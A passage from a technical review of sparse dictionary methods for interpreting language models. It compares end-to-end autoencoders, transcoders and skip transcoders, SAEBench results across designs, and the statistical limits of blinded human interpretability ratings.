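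The end-to-end dictionary reproduced this component well on first tokens (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly on other tokens (0.262). It had about 25,000 live latents, compared with about 33,000 in the standard dictionary, so this one direction explains only a small part of the difference.

### Training on the model's output

To train an end-to-end dictionary, Braun and colleagues run the language model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust only the dictionary, using the loss

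loss = KL divergence between the two sets of predictions + λ‖f‖₁

This loss does not require x̂ to resemble x. A second version, with downstream matching, also penalises the squared difference between the two runs' activations at every later layer. It still doesn't penalise differences at the dictionary's own layer, so the dictionary can drop components that later layers do not use. The layer 10 example uses this second version.

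The main experiments used dictionaries of 46,080 latents for layer 6 of GPT-2 small. At L0 values between 50 and 300, the loss increase from either end-to-end version was less than 45% of the standard dictionary's. To keep the loss increase to about 0.14, the standard dictionary needed 69 active latents per token and the output-only version needed 28. The version with downstream matching had a slightly smaller increase, about 0.125, with 37 latents. Widening the standard dictionary or doubling its training data made no noticeable difference.

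Some of this advantage is expected, because end-to-end training optimises almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. Braun and colleagues argue that this is legitimate, since an explanation of a network should account for its performance. The comparison also used a ReLU dictionary with an L1 penalty as its baseline, and newer activation functions already improve on that.

Matching only the model's output has two drawbacks. The activations in later layers differed much more from the originals than with a standard dictionary, so the model was computing similar predictions in a different way. Two output-only dictionaries trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many sets of directions can produce the same predictions. Training the dictionary to match later layers' activations as well largely fixed both problems. Training either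 version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training.

The reconstructions were also much shorter than the original activations. At layer 6, they averaged 31% of the original length for the output-only version and 56% with downstream matching, compared with 92% for the standard dictionary. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each block processes it, so a shortened activation can still lead to similar predictions, but it is smaller relative to what later layers add to it.

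### What happens to end-to-end latents

End-to-end training seems to reduce feature splitting, though not everywhere. At layer 6, the standard dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by", while the end-to-end dictionary with downstream matching had latents that covered "by" or "from" in many different contexts. But in another region of the map, the end-to-end dictionary had 48 latents, mostly for the token that separates documents, and the standard one had two.

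Broader latents were not clearly easier to describe. Braun and colleagues scored about 200 latents per dictionary by having one language model describe each latent and another predict its activations from the description. At similar L0, the version with downstream matching and the standard dictionary scored about the same in all three layers. At a similar loss increase, the end-to-end latents scored 0.08 higher in layer 2 and 0.10 higher in layer 6, with no clear difference in layer 10. The end-to-end dictionaries in this comparison were much sparser, which may explain their higher scores.

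Training a dictionary to imitate the model's computation only at the end of training gives much of the same fidelity with less compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained dictionaries on squared error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. Because the two terms can differ in size by a factor of 50 to 1,000, the method rescales the divergence on each batch to match the squared error. This final stage reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but did worse at 20.

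Karvonen also restricted the final stage to a very small correction, a rank-2 change to the dictionary's weights, which achieved more than half of the improvement. Much of the fidelity gap therefore seems to come from a simple error that training can correct late, without learning a new dictionary. This makes a large fidelity gap weaker evidence that a dictionary is full of unimportant latents.

Full end-to-end training may make the latents worse for some purposes. In Karvonen's experiments, dictionaries trained this way roughly matched the fine-tuned ones in fidelity but did notably worse on several SAEBench tests, including the one for absorption. One possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, whereas standard training shuffles activations from many texts. Karvonen also suggests that the latents might be closer to the model's own computation but harder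 to recognise with current tests.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another. With ordinary autoencoders, these effects have to be traced through the MLP's neurons, whose response depends on the rest of the input, so a connection measured on one text may be absent on another.

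A transcoder replaces those neurons with its own latents. If latent i is in an earlier layer than latent j, its direct contribution to j's pre-activation on the same token is

f_i(x) × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and e_j is the encoder direction of latent j. Only the first factor depends on the text. If d_i · e_j is 0.6, latent i contributes 2.4 when its activation is 4 and 0.6 when its activation is 1. If the product is negative, latent i always makes j less likely to be active. Researchers can read the second factor from the trained weights without running the model at all.

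In the same way, comparing a latent's encoder direction with the model's embedding of every token shows which tokens directly excite the latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Eastern European surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what latents detect without seeing any text that activated them. They used one latent's connections to latents for semicolons, surnames and years to guess that it detected semicolons in academic citations. The text that activated it most strongly confirmed the guess.

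Contributions from other tokens pass through attention heads, so their formula includes an additional factor for how strongly one token attends to another. The method takes these attention patterns as given and does not explain them.

### Conflicting results on fidelity

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Transcoders matched or beat the autoencoders' trade-off between sparsity and fidelity in all three models, and their lead seemed to grow with model size. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so the autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage.

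In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that transcoders on Gemma 2 2B increased the model's loss more than autoencoders did at the same L0, the opposite of the earlier result. They suggest that transcoders may not suit larger models or Gemma's gated MLPs, that JumpReLU may help autoencoders more, or that one of the two teams made a coding error. Other improvements in training could also have favoured autoencoders. For instance, the earlier study used no method for preventing dead latents.

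Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that plain transcoders also did worse when they used TopK instead of JumpReLU and were trained on Pythia-160M, which has ordinary MLPs. Gated MLPs and JumpReLU therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Training probably matters too, since their transcoder with 64 active latents did worse than the one with 32.

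More recent comparisons favour transcoders again. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two designs in an image-generation model, using the same architecture and training. Transcoders had similar or slightly lower error at matched L0 in all six configurations. The error was measured in the MLP's output, not as an effect on the generated image.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compares a transcoder with an autoencoder on a small language model whose MLPs keep only 8 of 8,192 neurons active on each token, so the true output directions are known. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's error in predicting the output was about a quarter as large as the autoencoder's. These MLPs have almost the same form as a TopK transcoder, which probably helped, although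 the advantage persisted with different numbers of active latents and with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training. Nobody knows whether the MLP computation in an ordinary model has such a sparse form.

### The skip connection

Paulo and colleagues improved transcoders by adding a direct linear path from input to output:

x̂ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

For any fixed set of k active latents, a plain transcoder's output can vary in at most k directions, while the MLP's output can vary in many more. The extra matrix W_skip represents the part of the computation that is roughly linear and common to all inputs, so the latents only need to represent the rest.

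The table compares the three designs. Fuzzing measures how accurately a language model can use a description of a latent to judge whether the tokens highlighted in a text are the ones that activate the latent. Loss increase is the percentage by which the original model's loss rises when the dictionary's output replaces the MLP's. Paulo and colleagues trained plain transcoders only on Pythia-160M.

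| Model and k | Fuzzing: autoencoder | Fuzzing: transcoder | Fuzzing: skip transcoder | Loss increase: autoencoder | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M, 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M, 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
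| Llama 3.2 1B, 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The skip connection reduced the loss increase without lowering the fuzzing score. But the latents do not explain what passes through W_skip, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting W_skip to future work. An autoencoder could not use a skip connection, because W_skip could copy the input to the output.

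### Readable latents and traceable computation

The fuzzing scores suggest that transcoder latents are easier to describe than autoencoder latents, although the advantage was smallest on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model. Descriptions of transcoder latents also remained accurate for weaker activations, where descriptions of autoencoder latents became less reliable. The two designs performed about equally on a noisy test of absorption.

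An earlier blinded comparison found a much smaller difference. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder latents and 50 autoencoder latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M and judged each from the examples that activated it most strongly. They rated 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the autoencoder latents as interpretable, and were unsure about 8 in each group.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the MLP's input, because a transcoder's encoder reads that input, whereas Paulo and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP's output. Part of the higher fuzzing score may therefore come from reading the input rather than from the change of target. The blinded sample was too small to settle this.

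A latent that people can describe well may not be useful for tracing because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the network may not use that feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 public transcoders and found that many latents were near copies of single MLP neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations.

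The neuron copies also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's match with the MLP's local computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small input changes affect the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron copies alone scored the same, and the remaining latents alone scored about 0.05. These latents were also less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder with another random seed.

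Many of the latents were still readable, and some represented things that no single neuron did. The researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best predicted each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. The researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts, and their study included no systematic human ratings. These latents may be better than neurons for finding text that matches a description. A connection traced through one of them is weaker evidence about how the model reached its answer.

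## Does better reconstruction carry over to other tests?

Researchers usually judge a new design by its sparsity-fidelity curve. The later designs beat the standard ReLU autoencoder on this measure, but the gaps among the later designs are small and their order changes from study to study. Results on other tests only partly match these curves. In SAEBench, which compared more than 200 dictionaries, the ReLU design came last on reconstruction and on several other tests. But Matryoshka dictionaries did best on most of the tests, despite ranking fifth of seven on reconstruction.

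### Head-to-head results on reconstruction

Gao and colleagues compared TopK, ReLU, gated and ProLU (an earlier design with a trained threshold) autoencoders with 32,768 latents each. At the same L0, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU, and about the same error as the gated design. Its advantage over ReLU grew as the dictionaries got wider.

TopK's advantage was even larger when the language model ran on the reconstructions. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, TopK raised the model's prediction loss less than any other design, including the gated one. Even at equal squared error, its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. Correcting for shrinkage by re-estimating the sizes of the active latents made up only part of ReLU's deficit.

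Anthropic's replication found that TopK and gated dictionaries performed about equally well, and both did much better than the standard ReLU design. This strengthens the case against ReLU, especially since the team had put more work into tuning its standard autoencoders than the two newer designs.

In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents and 8 billion training tokens. The dictionaries covered the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output at three layers. At a given L0, JumpReLU consistently raised the model's loss less than the gated design did, and it matched TopK or did slightly better. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement and report very similar results from preliminary experiments on the Pythia models.

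Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, it also had lower squared error than JumpReLU and raised the model's loss less at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower squared error than JumpReLU at every level, but it raised the model's loss less only at an L0 of 16, the sparsest setting.

In each of these three studies, the newly proposed design ranked at or near the top. Researchers often tune their training settings on the design they are proposing, a confound that Shi and colleagues also raise for transcoders. Small leads in such comparisons are therefore weak evidence.

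### Why the order changes

Some designs take more computation to train than others, so the result depends on whether researchers equalise the number of latents or the amount of computation. Gao and colleagues gave every design the same number of latents, which favours designs that need more computation, such as gated and Matryoshka. The original study of the gated design instead gave the standard autoencoders 50% more latents to make up for the gated design's extra computation. Equalising computation favours designs that need less of it, such as JumpReLU. Gao and colleagues also point out that an autoencoder with more latents to choose from can reach a low error more easily, so its low error is weaker evidence that its latents are good.

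The measure of fidelity matters too, as the comparison of BatchTopK with JumpReLU shows. Loss recovered also depends on the reference point. Most researchers replace the activation with zeros, but some use the average activation, which usually raises the loss less. In the earlier example, reconstructions that raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2 scored 96% relative to zeros. If using the average raised the loss to 4.0, they would score only 80%. At any one site, this choice changes the scores but not the designs' ranking, because every design has the same two reference losses.

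A high loss recovered can make a poor reconstruction look good. The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this measure, but when GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Dead latents make a dictionary narrower than its nominal width. In the JumpReLU study, about 40% of the latents in the gated dictionaries at layer 20 were dead, which left roughly 79,000 of 131,000 in use. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained a second version of the gated design, in which the decoder columns could vary in length and the auxiliary term could train the decoder. This version avoided dead latents without the periodic resets that the original needed, but its sparsity-fidelity curve was similar. Dead latents are therefore unlikely to explain why the gated design fell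 behind JumpReLU.

High-frequency latents may explain part of that gap. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more latents than gated ones that were active on over 10% of tokens, though never more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that gated dictionaries may already be close to the best reconstruction possible without such latents. If so, penalizing these latents to remove them from a JumpReLU dictionary would also reduce its lead.

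### What SAEBench tests

SAEBench avoids some of these problems because Karvonen and colleagues trained all the dictionaries on the same data, in the same order. They covered seven designs: ReLU, p-annealing, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For each design, they trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Every run used 500 million tokens.

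The comparison holds width and data equal, but not compute. The designs that rely on a sparsity penalty could also miss their target L0. The encoders also differed in small ways. Yin and colleagues note that the released ReLU and TopK encoders subtract the decoder's offset b_dec from the activation before encoding it, while the JumpReLU encoders do not. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this step either made no difference or helped slightly.

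The suite has eight metrics:

- **Loss recovered** is the usual measure of fidelity, with zeros as the reference point.
- **Automated interpretability** uses the language model GPT-4o mini to describe a latent and then to predict which of 14 passages activate it. Four of the passages do activate the latent and ten are random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time.
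- **Sparse probing** checks whether one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept. The 35 tasks include recognising a text's language, a person's profession and the sentiment of a review.
- **Absorption** uses the first-letter task. It measures how much of the dictionary's representation of a letter comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. If the main latents contribute 1 unit along the letter's direction and other latents contribute 3, the score for that word is 0.75.
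- **RAVEL** (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. For example, the model should come to place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at making the change and success at leaving other facts alone.
- **Unlearning** sets latents associated with biology to negative values whenever they activate. It measures how far this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology, provided that accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.
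- **Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. For example, the researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. They then remove the latents most associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions on balanced data.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as dentist and architect. It removes the latents most relevant to one class and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others.

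For SCR, suppose the biased classifier is right about professions 60% of the time, and one trained directly on professions is right 90% of the time. If removing the gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, that is half of the possible gain, so the SCR score is 0.5. For TPP, suppose removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by 2 on average. The score for that class is then 0.18.

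For the main results on both metrics, the researchers removed 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. The designs ranked and differed in similar ways when the researchers removed any number from 5 to 50, but not when they removed 500.

### How the rankings differ

Karvonen and colleagues focus on the 65,000-latent dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered, ranking from best to worst as BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 from 100 to 500, most differences nearly disappeared, and only p-annealing and ReLU remained clearly behind.

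This order does not fully match the earlier studies. TopK ranked above JumpReLU here, but not on Gemma 2 9B. BatchTopK also ranked above JumpReLU, but Bussmann and colleagues found, on the same layer of the same model, that BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions better only in the sparsest setting. The studies differ in training length, dictionary width and tuning, so the cause of the mismatch is unclear.

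The designs ranked differently on the other metrics. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Its lead was largest on absorption and SCR, at 30% to 40%. On sparse probing its lead was so small that Karvonen and colleagues described it as only near the best when they announced the results. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other designs.

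SAEBench's Matryoshka dictionaries use BatchTopK to choose the active latents, so they differ from the plain BatchTopK dictionaries mainly in their nested reconstruction loss. This change lowered the design from first place to fifth on reconstruction but put it first on five other metrics, so a researcher who looked only at the reconstruction frontier would have rejected it.

Matryoshka's lead on five metrics may overstate its advantage. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, has since advised against using SCR and TPP to evaluate dictionaries. Without those two metrics, Matryoshka leads on three of the remaining six, one of them narrowly.

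The ranking of gated and p-annealed dictionaries also depended on the test. Gated dictionaries recovered more of the loss, while p-annealed dictionaries consistently had less absorption.

ReLU came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But it was comparable to the other designs on unlearning, and the 65,000-latent ReLU dictionaries had the best results on probing with a single latent at L0 values above 200. This lead means little because probing scores covered a narrow range. It matters more that every dictionary clearly beat the baseline of 0.65, which uses a single number from the residual stream instead of a latent.

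Better reconstruction therefore carries over roughly to the other tests. The later designs reconstruct much better than ReLU and also score better on four other metrics. TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU and p-annealed dictionaries differ less in reconstruction, and those smaller differences did not come with better scores on the other metrics. The researchers found these designs hard to tell apart on most of the suite. Better reconstruction may not have caused the later designs' higher scores over ReLU, since they also choose latents differently.

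In the first version of the benchmark, released in December 2024, ReLU dictionaries seemed to have less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU ones. Karvonen and colleagues then improved how they trained the ReLU dictionaries, and the new ones had the most absorption of all. They think the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents. A dictionary with many dead latents has fewer specific latents that could absorb a general one, so it can score well on absorption even though it is poorly trained.

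### Width and sparsity

Widening the dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores also fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka.

Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of removed latents from 5 to 500 to test whether wide dictionaries do worse on SCR simply because removing 20 latents changes a smaller part of them. Most designs still did worse when wider. They suggest that each concept is spread over more latents by feature splitting and absorption, both of which Matryoshka training limits. ReLU doesn't fit this explanation, because its SCR scores also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although they remained the lowest of any design.

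All the dictionaries were trained on the same number of tokens. Wider ones usually need more training to converge, so some of the decline might come from stopping too early. But the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have up to a million latents and were trained for much longer, followed the same pattern. Loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. The Gemma Scope dictionaries all use JumpReLU, so they don't test whether Matryoshka's advantage continues at that size.

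The best L0 also depends on the test:

| L0 | Tests on which it tends to do better |
|---|---|
| Low | Automated interpretability |
| Moderate | Sparse probing, SCR |
| High | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, TPP |

Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They had not expected RAVEL and TPP scores to be better at values above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. They attribute this to very sparse codes having to combine several concepts in each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to change separately.

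Gao and colleagues had found a similar conflict with different tests on GPT-2 small. As L0 rose, simple rules about sequences of tokens became worse at describing when latents were active. But the latents became better at identifying known concepts, and removing one affected fewer of the model's possible next tokens. These gains reversed at an L0 of 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the activations.

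These trends can distort a comparison between designs. Suppose one dictionary has an L0 of 80 and another, which missed its target, has an L0 of 120. The second may have a better TPP score only because it is less sparse. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise comparing designs at several levels of sparsity.

### How far the benchmark's results reach

The evidence against relying on reconstruction comes mainly from one layer of one model. On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction results were similar to those on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear. Karvonen and colleagues think that a model this small represents concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for the tests to work. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the rankings would hold on models much larger than Gemma-2-2B.

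Tests such as probing and SCR also need concepts with known labels, so they cover only a small fraction of the latents in each dictionary. The unlearning test was especially limited because Gemma-2-2B answered questions well enough on only one of the available test sets. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, unlearning scores were close to zero at the latest layer tested, regardless of dictionary width.

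Karvonen and colleagues add that their scores may miss what researchers learn by examining latents by hand. They also don't combine the eight metrics into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary. Calling an architecture "best on five of eight" gives every metric equal weight, but someone who needs accurate reconstructions would have good reason to choose BatchTopK instead.

*CE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, scored the predicted interpretability of 36 dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, covering all of SAEBench's designs except Matryoshka. TopK and p-annealing consistently scored highest, although they had ranked second and sixth on reconstruction. However, *CE-Bench* uses SAEBench's results as its ground truth, so its agreement with them is not independent evidence.

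### Choosing a design by its frontier

Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU for the original Gemma Scope collection partly because it had a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. They also wanted the number of active latents to vary between tokens, which TopK does not allow. SAEBench's results give little reason to expect a slight gain in reconstruction to improve anything else, but the second reason does not depend on that gain.

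Better reconstruction can come with lower interpretability scores. *Tree SAE* (2026) compares several designs, including one based on matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. This design had the best reconstruction, but its latents scored lowest on automated interpretability, and their score fell further as L0 rose.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates the problem in a toy model where the true features are known, by comparing trained dictionaries with one that contained exactly the right directions. When L0 was lower than the true number of active features, the trained dictionaries had lower squared error than the correct one, so the correct one would look worse on a plot of L0 against error. The trained dictionaries reduced their error by mixing correlated features, much as a single "mammal" latent can reduce its average error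 by including some of the "pig" feature.

Anthropic's researchers raised a related concern about methods that reduce shrinkage. A method that only corrects the sizes of the latent activations can greatly reduce reconstruction error without changing the dictionary's directions, so it would not help someone who uses those directions to interpret the model.

Reconstruction error is still useful for finding failed training runs and comparing versions of a single design, where other scores are often too noisy. Chanin found that no other metric separated dictionaries as clearly as squared error. To choose between designs with similar curves, researchers need to test the property they want to use. For example, someone looking for a latent that activates on every instance of a concept should measure absorption, and may have to accept a slightly higher reconstruction error.

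## Do people find one design's latents easier to understand?

Four comparisons from 2024 tested this, and none found a clear difference between designs in how many latents people could interpret. In each, raters read passages that activate a latent and judged whether the passages had something in common, without knowing which design the latent came from. The samples were small, so the studies could have missed differences large enough to matter.

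| Study | Designs | Latents rated | What raters saw | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gated study | Gated, standard | 342 | A dashboard for each latent, with its strongest examples | Yes, maybe, no |
| Anthropic | TopK, gated, standard | 100 | Strongest examples, plus examples from the seven highest activation ranges | 1 to 5 for consistency, 1 to 5 for complexity |
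| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, JumpReLU study | JumpReLU, TopK, gated | 405 | Summary information and examples of all strengths | Yes, maybe, no |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Transcoder, standard | 100 | Strongest examples | Interpretable, maybe, uninterpretable |

### Gated and standard dictionaries

The raters in the gated study were authors on the paper or their colleagues, and all had experience of interpreting latents. Five of them rated latents from Pythia-2.8B. Each rated one gated and one standard latent at each of 15 combinations of layer and site, which made 150 latents in total. Seven raters did the same for 12 combinations in Gemma-7B, except that one of them rated two latents from each dictionary instead of one, which made 192 in total. The raters wrote down an explanation of each latent if they could find one, then chose an answer.

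Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2. They compared the scores of gated and standard latents in pairs with the same rater, layer and site. Pairing removes some noise, because a strict rater or a difficult layer lowers both scores in a pair.

On average, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. That is the difference you would get by moving 13 in every 100 latents up by one answer, for example from "maybe" to "yes". A one-sided test gave p = 0.060, which narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off. If people found the two designs equally easy to interpret, a gap at least this large in favour of gated latents would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Gated latents also scored higher in each model separately, with p = 0.15 for Pythia-2.8B and p = 0.13 for Gemma-7B.

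The preprint and the conference version give the same overall figures but word the conclusion differently. In the preprint, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that gated latents were at least comparable to standard ones, but not definitively more interpretable. In the conference version, they called the two designs "similarly interpretable". The earlier wording fits the data better, because the interval includes at most a small disadvantage for gated latents, while its upper end is an advantage equivalent to moving 13 in every 100 latents from "no" to "yes".

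The conference version also gives two confidence levels for the interval, 90% in the text and 95% in a figure caption. The p-value supports the 90% level, because a 90% interval starts at about zero when a one-sided p-value is close to 0.05. A 95% interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.28.

The blinding in the gated study may have been imperfect. Anthropic's researchers noticed that weak activations look different in gated and TopK dictionaries than in standard ones, so they hid these activations from their own raters. If the gated study's dashboards showed weak activations, experienced raters could sometimes have guessed the design. The raters were the gated design's inventors and their colleagues, so any resulting bias would probably have favoured gated latents.

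### TopK, gated and standard dictionaries

Anthropic's team wanted to check whether better reconstruction had made latents harder to understand. Their consistency scale ran from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for a clear pattern with no exceptions. On their complexity scale, 1 meant a single token, such as an opening bracket, and 5 meant a theme that unites diverse contexts, such as feelings of togetherness. The complexity scale is useful because a dictionary of single-token latents could be perfectly consistent and still reveal little about the model.

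The team found no discernible difference between the dictionaries and concluded that any difference must be slight. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 100. The automated part of the comparison used four dictionaries. If the hand-rated latents came equally from the same four, each dictionary contributed 25. Assuming that ratings within a dictionary have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% margin on the difference between two dictionaries is

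1.96 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.55

This is more than half a point on a five-point scale. The team also warned that its error bars were probably too narrow, because one or two unintelligible latents could greatly change a dictionary's average consistency.

Hiding the weak activations helped keep the raters from telling which design a latent came from, but it also meant that they could not judge activations in a range where the designs visibly differ. The team was unsure whether weak activations need to be interpretable at all.

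For the automated part, the team scored 200 to 250 latents from each dictionary by how well a language model's descriptions predicted their activations. A gated dictionary and a TopK dictionary with k = 20 scored as well as a standard dictionary that was sparser but had a much larger squared reconstruction error. However, the gated and TopK latents have fewer weak activations, which may make their activations easier to predict.

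### How large a difference could the ratings miss?

The JumpReLU study has the most ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues selected 81 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, taking those with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150 for each combination of three designs, three layers and three sites. Five raters each judged whether one latent from every dictionary mostly responded to a single kind of thing. Their answers were similar for the three designs, although automated scores in the same paper differed slightly.

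Each design received 135 ratings. If about half of them were "yes", the 95% margin on the difference between two designs is

1.96 × √(0.25/135 + 0.25/135) ≈ 0.12

Even if two designs had the same share of "yes" ratings in the sample, their true shares could differ by up to about 12 percentage points in either direction, or nearly 16,000 latents in a dictionary of 131,000. The study found no difference between the designs, but it can't rule one out.

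A study of this size would also miss a true difference of 12 points about half the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same reliability would take about 1,570 latents per design, nearly 12 times as many as the study used.

The margin depends on the share of "yes" ratings and is widest at 50%. At 80% it would be about 10 points. But the formula treats all ratings as independent, which they probably were not. Each rater judged the same number of latents from each design, so a strict rater lowers every design's score equally. However, some raters may be stricter on some designs than on others, and five raters are too few to average this out.

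Latents from the same dictionary may also resemble one another. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.1, the 135 ratings provide only as much information as about 96 independent ones, and the margin rises to 14 points.

Comparing the designs at a single level of sparsity is even harder, because each design had only 45 ratings at each L0, which gives a margin of about 21 points. One design's latents could be considerably easier to understand at an L0 of 20 but no easier at 150, and the study might not detect this.

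The transcoder comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues used even fewer latents, so the difference of 6 percentage points in the share of latents rated interpretable has a margin of error of about 16 points.

However, 16 of the 38 interpretable autoencoder latents appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder latents. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred such comparisons. The researchers had not set out to test for this difference, so it needs confirmation, but it suggests that two designs can have equal shares of interpretable latents and still differ in how informative those latents are.

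None of the four comparisons included BatchTopK or Matryoshka dictionaries, so they neither support nor contradict Matryoshka's lead on SAEBench. Ratings of this kind would probably not reveal Matryoshka's main advantage, which is less absorption. To notice absorption, raters would also need to see passages where the latent should have been active but was not.

### The tanh penalty

Anthropic's team did report a clear difference in readability on one occasion, when it tried the tanh penalty in early 2024. For a latent activation f, this penalty is

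(A/B) × tanh(Bf)

where A and B are constants. With A and B both set to 1, for example, the slope is 0.99 at an activation of 0.1, close to that of an L1 penalty, but only 0.01 at an activation of 3.

In a February 2024 report, Anthropic judged that tanh made latents much harder to interpret, despite the better frontier, but the report gives no ratings or sample size. The team traced the problem to high-frequency latents. Dictionaries trained with tanh had many more of them than those trained with L1, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. Changing A and B or details of the autoencoder did not fix this.

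The team considered whether an L1 penalty prevents high-frequency latents because it keeps penalising strong activations. In the simplest version of this theory, a strong enough tanh penalty would also remove them, but it did not.

By June the team had softened its view, though it had not tested tanh again. Anthropic's TopK dictionaries also had many high-frequency latents, and these did not seem to be a problem when the code was very sparse.

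In January 2025, Anthropic published a training recipe that brought back the tanh penalty and combined it with JumpReLU. For a latent whose direction has length 1, the penalty is proportional to tanh(4f), which is 0.38 at an activation of 0.1 and over 0.99 at any activation above 0.7. It therefore roughly counts the strongly active latents, much like JumpReLU's original L0 penalty. Anthropic offered the recipe as a starting point and had not tested all its parts separately. None of these three updates includes a blinded rating of latents trained with tanh, so the evidence that tanh makes latents harder to understand remains informal.

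### Which designs have high-frequency latents?

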